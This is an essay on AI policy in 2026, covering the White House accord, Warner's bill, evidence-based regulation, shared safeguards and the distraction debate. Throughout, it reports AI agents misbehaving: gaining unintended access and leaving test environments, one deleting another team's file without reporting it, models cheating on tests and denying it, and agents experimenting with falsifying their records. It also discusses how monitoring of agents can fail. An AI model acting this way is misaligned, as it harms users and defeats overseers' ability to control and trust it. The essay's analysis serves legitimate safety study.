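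They particularly oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands by requiring licences or banning open models. To work, such a policy has to bind every capable developer in every country, and it concentrates power in the licensed companies. They also point out that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A fraudulent email may look just like a business email, so an email filter has a better chance of stopping the fraud than the model that wrote the text.

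Their alternative is resilience, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever form the harm takes. Fixing software flaws faster protects against both human hackers and AI agents. Companies that make DNA to order can screen out dangerous sequences whether the customer consulted an AI model or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor also include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a free press, because people need to learn about a problem before they can respond.

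A hypothetical example shows the appeal of defences outside the model. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 95% of attempted attacks. Once someone publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers switch to it and the safeguards stop none. Now suppose an attack must instead get past three outside defences, each of which stops 70% of attempts. If the defences fail independently, only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of attacks succeed, and a new model doesn't remove them. But they may not fail independently, because an AI system good enough to beat one defence might well beat the other two. Resilience also offers little help against a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover.

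### Attackers and laboratories

Events in 2026 have weakened the part of this argument that relies on slow adoption. Slow adoption protects people from harms that come through widespread use, such as a hospital relying on a bad tool. It does less to protect them from attackers, who don't need a safety regulator's approval, and reports of hacking with AI have multiplied since 2024. It also does less to prevent harm during a company's internal tests, which require no adoption. OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had meant to give them, so AI systems can gain power without people handing it over.

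Other parts have held up better. Ordinary precautions would probably have limited the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI staff could stop the tests once they understood the problem. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let defenders use its restricted hacking model to repair software, was close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended. But it was possible only because Anthropic held the model back for a while, which is closer to nonproliferation.

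The two researchers had already narrowed their claim in November 2025, when they and members of the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", roughly a system able to do everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that transparency and auditing are useful, and that governments should watch for AI secretly speeding up its own development. They still disagreed about how likely strong AGI was to arrive soon. Someone who sees today's AI as a normal technology can therefore still want the government to be prepared for that to change.

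### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a page of voluntary commitments at the White House. OpenAI agents had recently obtained data from federal agencies, and Amodei and other company heads were calling for slower development. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* had pointed out that none of them had named a model they would delay. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance still preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

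The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" is better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That name is confusing because the accord covers frontier models in general, and Trump ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

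The signatories begin from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that follow:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It looks at areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that models don't hack into other systems.
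2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties. When reporters asked why technology leaders deserved to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

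The second layer fits the recent failures well. OpenAI's idle monitoring software is the kind of gap an internal checking team should find. Anthropic had also reported four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems from test environments. But a checking team also needs executives who listen to it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed warnings from their own staff months before the first break-ins (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A determined board committee might prevent leaders from dismissing such warnings again.

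The larger weakness is that the layers test whether a company's controls work as the company intended but set no standard for how good the controls have to be. The accord has no capability threshold, and none of its layers requires a company to stop at a given level of danger. The areas it names also leave out discrimination and the treatment of suicidal users, so it does little to address the concerns of people who put present harms first.

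Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), published earlier that month, had warned against letting voluntary commitments substitute for law indefinitely. The best defence of the accord is that companies can use it to find out which audits work before Congress makes them compulsory. A date for that decision would help, but the accord doesn't set one.

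### The bill Ted Cruz blocked

On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory system by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected. The two approaches differed on nearly every practical point:

| | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies, at regular meetings | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
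| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | The board gets access to new models at least 45 days before release |
| Serious incidents | Reports to a committee of the company's board | Reports to the government within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards |

Cruz said he shared the concern about safety and was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with another Republican and a Democrat. He thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. These are reasonable objections to a bill that did not yet have a number. They would have been more persuasive if a better bill had been close, but Everett and Gold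 (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would restrain themselves voluntarily. Some Republicans also want compulsory rules. Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing before release. Earlier in September, John Kennedy had tried to pass an AI Emergency Button Act, which the Senate also blocked, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A week after the accord, Democrats were pressing the White House over an AI framework that it was still keeping secret, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).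 Such secrecy is hard to reconcile with a policy of waiting for evidence.

### Who holds the evidence

People who want to wait for evidence assume that it will come. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of proof favours inaction, because companies hold much of the data and choose what to disclose. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that are familiar and simple to count than harms that are spread thinly or have never happened before. A demand for strong proof therefore filters out new and hidden risks, however serious they are.

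For example, OpenAI left the original rate out of its figures on users in distress, so neither legislators nor independent scientists could tell how many faulty responses remained.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for evidence-based AI policy to the tactics of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s, when companies demanded more research to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that critics of AI rules are wrong. By 1965 there was ample evidence that smoking killed people. The evidence for an AI catastrophe is much thinner, and some of those asking for more have no commercial interest in AI.

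They propose that the first rules should produce evidence. They list 15 goals for regulators, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Such rules need less proof in advance because they cost companies relatively little and help settle whether stricter rules are necessary.

The case for waiting depends on learning enough in the meantime, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Congress has one chance to pass a strict rule, now or in a year. The expected harm is 5 units during that year and 20 units afterwards. A rule passed now has a 10% chance of fitting the danger, so it prevents 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 units on average. If a year of good research raises that chance to 30%, the later rule prevents 0.30 × 20 = 6 units, and waiting is better. If companies keep the relevant data to themselves and the chance stays at 10%, the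 later rule prevents only 2 units, less than a rule passed now.

Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, made similar recommendations in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure about safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. They also wanted scientists to work towards a consensus on AI risks. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, should lead that work.

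The two papers differ more in emphasis than in the measures they list. Bommasani and colleagues want the strength of the evidence to guide how far a policy goes. In an earlier version of their proposal, they asked researchers to estimate marginal risk, the danger AI adds compared with existing tools such as search engines. Estimating marginal risk is a sensible way to avoid blaming AI for old problems. Casper and colleagues worry more about the risks that such estimates will miss.

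The California report, which Bommasani helped to lead, counts simulations, experiments and lessons from other industries as evidence, along with observed harm. It points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. By that standard, the laboratory experiments in which models deceived or blackmailed people are already evidence, and the Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence.

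Someone who sincerely wants to wait for evidence should therefore support laws that make companies disclose it, as Narayanan does. Cruz and the administration have a weaker claim to want evidence, because they have tried to override state AI laws before Congress has passed a replacement. The accord calls for companies to look for problems, but its four layers send the findings to each company's own board, and none of them requires anyone to tell Congress if an auditor discovers that a company's monitoring doesn't work.

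## The case for guardrails that serve both present and future risks

Amodei expects powerful AI within a few years, Narayanan expects AI to change the world slowly, and Raji studies systems that already fail people. Yet all three support outside checks on AI companies and some form of incident reporting. Overlaps like this have led several philosophers and policy researchers to argue that the choice between present and future risks is partly false.

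### Judging a risk and the politics of risk

*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) argues that people who disagree about AI risk are often having two arguments at once. One is about how likely a particular harm is, how bad it would be and whether anyone can reduce it. The other is political, and concerns who gains influence when everyone discusses that harm and whose problems stop getting attention. When company heads signed the extinction statement, some critics disputed the risk and others suspected a plan to avoid regulation. The likelihood of extinction and the motives of the signatories are separate questions, so evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

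Sætra and Danaher recommend judging each risk with a grid that companies already use, which plots likelihood against impact. In their tentative version, runaway AI that wipes out humanity is unlikely but has a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but does less damage overall. A company then decides whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. It can therefore acknowledge that extinction is possible and still tolerate the risk for now. Sætra and Danaher compare this to a chemical manufacturer, whose executives can plan for spills and for long-term threats to the whole business at the same meeting.

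The grid makes people state their assumptions, but it can't supply the likelihoods, which are much of what they disagree about. It also does little for people who distrust each other. Emily Bender has said that those who worry about extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Sætra and Danaher doubt that critics like her would agree to fill it in.

### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

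Such critics might still support the same law as the people they distrust. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people back a measure for different reasons without settling their underlying disagreements. Stix and Maas credit these agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. The method suits urgent problems when people are unlikely to resolve the underlying disputes soon.

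Disinformation is one example. People concerned with present harms may want to limit fake news broadcasts because they mislead voters, while people concerned with advanced AI may want the same limit because a society that can't agree on basic facts will handle a more dangerous technology badly. If both groups ask for the same rule, a legislator doesn't need to know which of them is right about superintelligence.

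Stix and Maas also cite scientists from several fields who united against missile defence systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists kept to concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003, and Stix and Maas think the researchers missed a chance to influence policy. Selected examples like these can't show that unity determined the outcomes. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were easing tensions, which also favoured a treaty.

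They acknowledge that an agreement can collapse without warning because nobody has discussed where it ends, and that it can cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. It can also be too vague to matter. Everyone can sign a promise of "responsible AI development", but a certificate that requires three named tests forces people to find out whether they agree. The White House accord is somewhat vague in this way because it set no standard for its layers of control.

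### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes the bolder claim that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Most writing about such catastrophes describes a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

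Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have left people unable to agree on what is true. Hackers can get in through insecure household devices, and governments watch their citizens so closely that many censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official announcements, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

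One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies also recovered, so the pandemic is evidence of resilience as well as fragility. The trigger in her scenario is also a large harm, since many people would call a blackout on three continents a catastrophe in its own right.

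The story better supports the weaker claim that present harms can make a later disaster worse. A country whose citizens trust official warnings will cope better with a blackout or an epidemic, whatever caused it. Some work on present harms therefore has a second benefit, but not all of it does, and Kasirzadeh agrees that not all social risks have existential implications. A biased salary estimate is wrong because it harms the applicant, and developers shouldn't need to link it to an existential risk before fixing it.

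### What counts as safety work

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed what AI safety researchers study. They searched two databases, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers, which they sorted into eight groups. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled examples that make a classifier unreliable. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues older work on making aircraft, medicines and computer systems safe.

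The review's search somewhat favoured that result. The search terms included "robust", which researchers often use for systems that cope with bad data, and the search left out most work that had not passed peer review, including online forums where people discuss catastrophic risk at length. It also ended in November 2023. The review shows that safety research was already broad, but a paper on mislabelled images may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

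Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a more direct reason to expect overlap. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both, so a team that learns to filter one may learn something about filtering the other. They argue that AI companies should stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams. Merging the teams would help specialists share methods, though a manager would still have to decide which problem they work on first.

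### Four shared measures

Incident reporting serves both kinds of risk because the same event can be a loss for a customer and a warning about future systems. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 121 severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the complaints, but a developer could use them to find faults that its own tests missed.

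METR's smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and did something deceptive, a combination that people who fear loss of control would look for. Neither collection gives a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. How much reporting helps with both kinds of risk also depends on its scope. A duty to report only catastrophes would miss a chatbot's part in a suicide, and a duty to report only injuries to customers would miss an agent that escaped its test environment and did no damage.

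Outside audits have a similar limit. A bias auditor and someone investigating a rogue agent both need access to the company's systems, independence from its managers and protection from retaliation. One law could provide all of this, but the two do quite different work. The bias auditor compares how a product treats different groups of applicants. The investigator may face the problem METR (2026) describes in the report on the Hugging Face break-in, where investigators had over a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to hand much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". An embedded evaluator would have more than six days for such work, but might know nothing about employment law.

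One organisation can cover both near-term and long-term risks if it hires for both. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker publishes test results on five general risks, including bias and data protection, and four catastrophic ones, including biological weapons and loss of control. The tests show how a finished model behaves, but not whether its developer ignored a warning while building it.

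The main reason to protect whistleblowers is that employees may know about such warnings, as some at OpenAI reportedly did before the break-ins. Whistleblowers can also expose present harms. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed the company's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls.

The two kinds of risk need slightly different laws, though. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, which includes discrimination, but training a dangerous model may break no law. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A statute that covers both risks would have to protect reports of serious danger as well as crime.

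Monitoring deployed agents means checking what they do while they work and alerting a person if something looks wrong. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. In an office, a monitor that caught this could save the team's work. The same monitor might catch an agent collecting passwords for a larger attack.

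Britain's AI Security Institute gave a model a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept looking for a way through until it ran code to reach internet services outside the institute's systems. This set off a security alert, and no damage followed, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the tests. But monitoring creates a present privacy risk, because software that follows an agent through a customer's files also sees what is in them. A developer can reduce this risk by recording the agent's actions and keeping as little of the customer's own material as possible.

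### Where the interests part

Kasirzadeh accepts that her two routes to catastrophe need different kinds of governance. For a sudden takeover, she suggests central control of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulating harms, she suggests many separate bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. She would combine the two, but they can conflict. Central control may leave a few companies with even more power, and concentrated power is one of the accumulating harms she describes.

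Withholding a model's weights shows this conflict clearly. It keeps a dangerous model from spreading to where the company can't recall it. But a researcher who has the weights can run thousands of hiring tests without the company's permission, and can repeat them after the company has retired the model. People who put present harms first don't all favour publication, since someone who downloads an image model can remove its filters and use it to make sexual deepfakes. Keeping weights private also doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in Gray Swan's tests of how often agents cheat, open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models did even worse.

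Restricting access to the strongest models causes a milder conflict. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, a small hospital could benefit from their repairs to common software but couldn't use the model to check its own software. The hospital may still have been better off than if hackers had been given the model too. The restriction made no difference to a teenager in distress, because the chatbot they used was already publicly available.

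Near-term and long-term risks compete more directly for staff. Someone who spends the year designing a test of whether a model will help create a pathogen isn't spending it on improving how the model responds to suicidal users, and if such a disaster is rare, the test may never visibly prevent anything.

### A budget of 100 staff

An invented example shows how far shared measures can settle the balance between present and future risks. A developer has 100 safety staff and three possible measures. Each measure needs a team of 50, and a second team on the same measure would only repeat the first team's work, so the developer can staff only two of the three. The scores below give the benefit per person, and the last three columns combine them using different weights for present harms.

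| Measure | Present benefit | Future benefit | Value at 25% weight on present | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor agents and investigate incidents | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| Improve responses to users in distress | 8 | 1 | 2.75 | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| Prepare for rare disasters | 1 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

At 25%, for instance, monitoring is worth 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.25. Monitoring is not the best measure at either end of the scale. Work on distress beats it only if present harms get more than two thirds of the weight, and work on disasters beats it only if they get less than four ninths. No weighting meets both conditions, so monitoring is always one of the best two measures, and the developer should always fund it.

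The other 50 people should work on disasters if present harms get less than about 53% of the weight, and on distress if present harms get more. Two managers could therefore agree about what each team would achieve and still disagree about how to spend half the budget. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's advice to judge every project on its merits doesn't resolve this, because the managers disagree about how to measure merit.

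The example also depends on the limit of 50 useful people per measure. If 100 people could all do equally useful work on one measure, a developer with a strong preference for addressing one kind of risk would assign everyone to the measure for that risk and no one to monitoring. Shared measures look best when each extra person on a specialised task adds less than the one before, which is common but not guaranteed.

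The case for monitoring is weaker if it stops working on stronger models. If its future benefit is 2 instead of 5, its value at equal weights falls to 4, below both alternatives, and the developer should drop it. Surprisingly, only developers who weight the two kinds of risk fairly evenly, with present harms at between a third and 58% of the total, would drop it. Those who favor one kind more heavily would keep it as their second choice.

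### Whether safeguards carry over to stronger models

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that work on current systems helps with future ones only if the two are similar enough, and that this has to be judged case by case. A method for supervising a model that only writes text may not work on one that controls a computer. But current systems have the advantage that researchers can test safeguards on them.

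Gray Swan's December results on cheating, in which an agent satisfies the checks on a task while defeating the task's purpose, are mildly encouraging. Across 25 scenarios, the best agents cheated in about 1% of runs and the worst in more than half. New and very capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest rates, so greater ability doesn't inevitably bring more cheating.

The results don't show why those models did better. Their developers may have trained them to give weight to the purpose of a task, or the models may have become better at detecting tests. The results also don't show how these models will behave on harder tasks, or how their successors will behave. A low rate can still mean many incidents when people use an agent heavily, since 1% of a million runs is 10,000.

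Small changes to a test can also change the result completely. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked an earlier OpenAI model, Astra, to demonstrate its own ability at chess. Astra secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, Astra used the program in none of five games. Five games are too few to prove much, but some apparent cheating may come from unclear instructions. A clearer instruction is an easy safeguard to add, although a developer can't write one for a trick that nobody has thought of.

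Detection is also difficult. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and it plants known opportunities to cheat so that software can tell automatically when an agent takes one. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The models cheated at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to 茄子, and reading their written reasoning didn't reveal every case. The institute thought the cheating depended heavily on how companies had trained the models, as well as on the models' ability.

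OpenAI has said that its more capable models have become harder to monitor, so monitoring shouldn't get a high score for future benefit just because it works today. Some kinds of monitoring may weaken more than others. Software that reads a model's reasoning fails if the reasoning leaves out what the model is doing, whereas a record of the files an agent opened doesn't depend on the model describing its actions accurately. That record is only useful while the agent can't alter it, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had experimented with falsifying their records.

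Neglecting small faults may also make larger ones more likely. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that holds generally, a company that stops an agent from faking its test results today also reduces a long-term risk, even if the company's monitoring software later becomes obsolete.

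Human supervision is a harder problem, because people may be unable to judge the work of a system that knows more than they do. Researchers can study this now with a method called sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises a model that knows more about a subject, and an expert then checks whether the supervision worked. The method can show that a weaker judge can guide a stronger model, but nobody could do the final check if the model surpassed every human expert.

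Legal protections will probably last longer than technical ones. An auditor's right of access and an employee's right to report danger don't depend on how a model reasons, so legislators wouldn't have to rewrite them for each generation of models. But these rights only help if someone inside or outside the company can still recognise that something is wrong.

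## Does attention to future danger crowd out present harms?

Even when some safeguards address both present and future risks, people still disagree about how to spend the rest of a safety budget. People who make the distraction argument, such as Gebru and Bender, think that talk of future danger has shifted this spending away from people AI already harms. Whether it has done so is a factual question, separate from how the money should be divided.

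The argument makes at least six claims, and some could be true while others are false. Each predicts a change that someone could look for. Each also requires that concern about extinction caused the change, because present harms can lose priority for other reasons.

| Where | What should have happened | The causal step that needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The public | People who read about extinction worry less about present harms | The stories themselves change what people worry about |
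| News | Stories about extinction replace stories about present harms | Editors would otherwise have given the space to present harms |
| Research | Researchers move from present harms to future ones | They move out of fear for the future, not for money or careers |
| Funding | Work on present harms gets less money | Donors take the money from that work, not from other causes |
| Law | Legislators pass fewer or weaker laws on present harms | Concern about future AI stops those laws, not lobbying or a veto |
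| Companies | Teams working on present harms lose staff or computing power | Managers give those resources to work on future risks, not to products |

### Four supposed effects

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) formalised the argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, the philosophers asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it had distracted from present harms.

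Investment easily passes the first test, since funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and its popularity is a more likely reason for the investment than warnings about extinction. ChatGPT also made more people worry about AI, so hype and fear would have risen together even if neither caused the other.

The claims about the other effects have similar problems. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they had money and access before anyone asked them about extinction, and tobacco and energy executives usually played down their industries' risks. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, but signed several bills on deepfakes.

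Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from a training dataset may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. They are right about the evidence, but an unsupported claim can still be true. Most of their counterexamples show that attention to present harms continued, whereas the argument requires only that there would otherwise have been more of it. California's deepfake laws don't show what its legislators would have done with the time they spent on SB 1047. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

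### What headlines did to 10,800 people

The best evidence is about the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments run in 2024, each with different participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

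Three groups each read five headlines with a few opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human survival, a second about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and importance, so the second asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third asked about all three. These are the effects of reading the headlines about existential risk:

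| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
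| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there is no reliable evidence that they made anyone less concerned about present harms.

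The −0.42 is the only result that fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the significance threshold. The result is intuitive, since a biased hiring program seems minor compared with human extinction. But the effect was slightly positive in the third study, which had more participants and asked each of them about every outcome instead of one chosen at random from each category. A small distraction effect is still possible, because failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there is none.

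Participants were more worried about immediate harms than existential risks to begin with. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which suggests that a ten-point scale is a poor way to compare extinction with job losses.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health.

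Institutions may behave differently from survey participants. A participant can rate every risk highly, but a Senate committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend that morning on hiring software. Companies and campaigners can also change a legislature's agenda without changing what the public fears. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes claims only that debating long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

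### News and podcasts

News space is limited, so coverage of future dangers could crowd out coverage of present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined which risks appeared in articles about AI from six regions. Existential risks came up in 6.7% of the North American articles and 9.0% of the European ones. Societal risks came up in about half the articles in each of these two regions, and legal and rights-related risks in about a third.

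These shares don't show how coverage changed over time, and they count a front-page interview the same as a short item on an inside page. But even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, editors would have given up fewer than one article in ten. Journalists also seem to focus more on concrete problems than researchers do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that misinformation and deliberate misuse ranked higher among risks in news stories than in academic papers on AI risk.

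Existential risk does feature prominently in some long interviews with technologists. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a popular technology interview show. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships. Someone who follows AI mainly through such programmes could reasonably feel that extinction gets too much attention.

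Whether that airtime is a distraction depends on how real the danger is. Koçak and colleagues found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values. If they agreed on the forecasts and causes, they would have much less reason to argue about distraction.

### What companies and universities publish

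In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They searched a research database for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model" and "GPT", and added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025.

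The researchers searched for safety papers using words such as "bias", "alignment" and "privacy", then had a language model check the results. A model sorted the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories, assigning each paper to one. The researchers split the credit for joint work, so a company that supplied two of a paper's four authors received credit for half the paper.

They searched separately for papers on areas where they thought deployed AI posed high risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After the adjustment for joint authorship, these papers made up 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers, or 4%, and 217 of the universities' 3,578, or 6%. The companies had 8 papers on misinformation and 6 on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. Neither group had any papers on addiction or on users forming relationships with chatbots, which is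 striking given the lawsuits that followed.

The 4% sounds worse than it is, because it is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, only about 16% of which concerned safety or reliability. The keyword search would also miss a paper on unfair treatment that didn't use one of the chosen words. The study avoids that problem in another estimate, for which two AI models reviewed the papers on testing and evaluation and judged that only 15–35% dealt substantively with what happens after release. The proportion was about the same for companies and universities.

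This is good evidence of neglect. To show displacement, Strauss and colleagues would also need to show that work on future dangers replaced work on present harms. They find that the companies' attention to bias faded while attention to alignment and testing grew. But the study's alignment category includes making a model helpful and functional, which a company would pay for even without any concern about extinction. They blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology (a preoccupation with existential risk) but test neither explanation.

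The ideological explanation doesn't easily account for universities, which neglected these areas nearly as much. Strauss and colleagues reply that the ideology spread to universities through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford. They also offer the simpler explanation that companies hold nearly all the data on how people use deployed systems. A university researcher who wants to study chatbot addiction may have no conversations to analyse.

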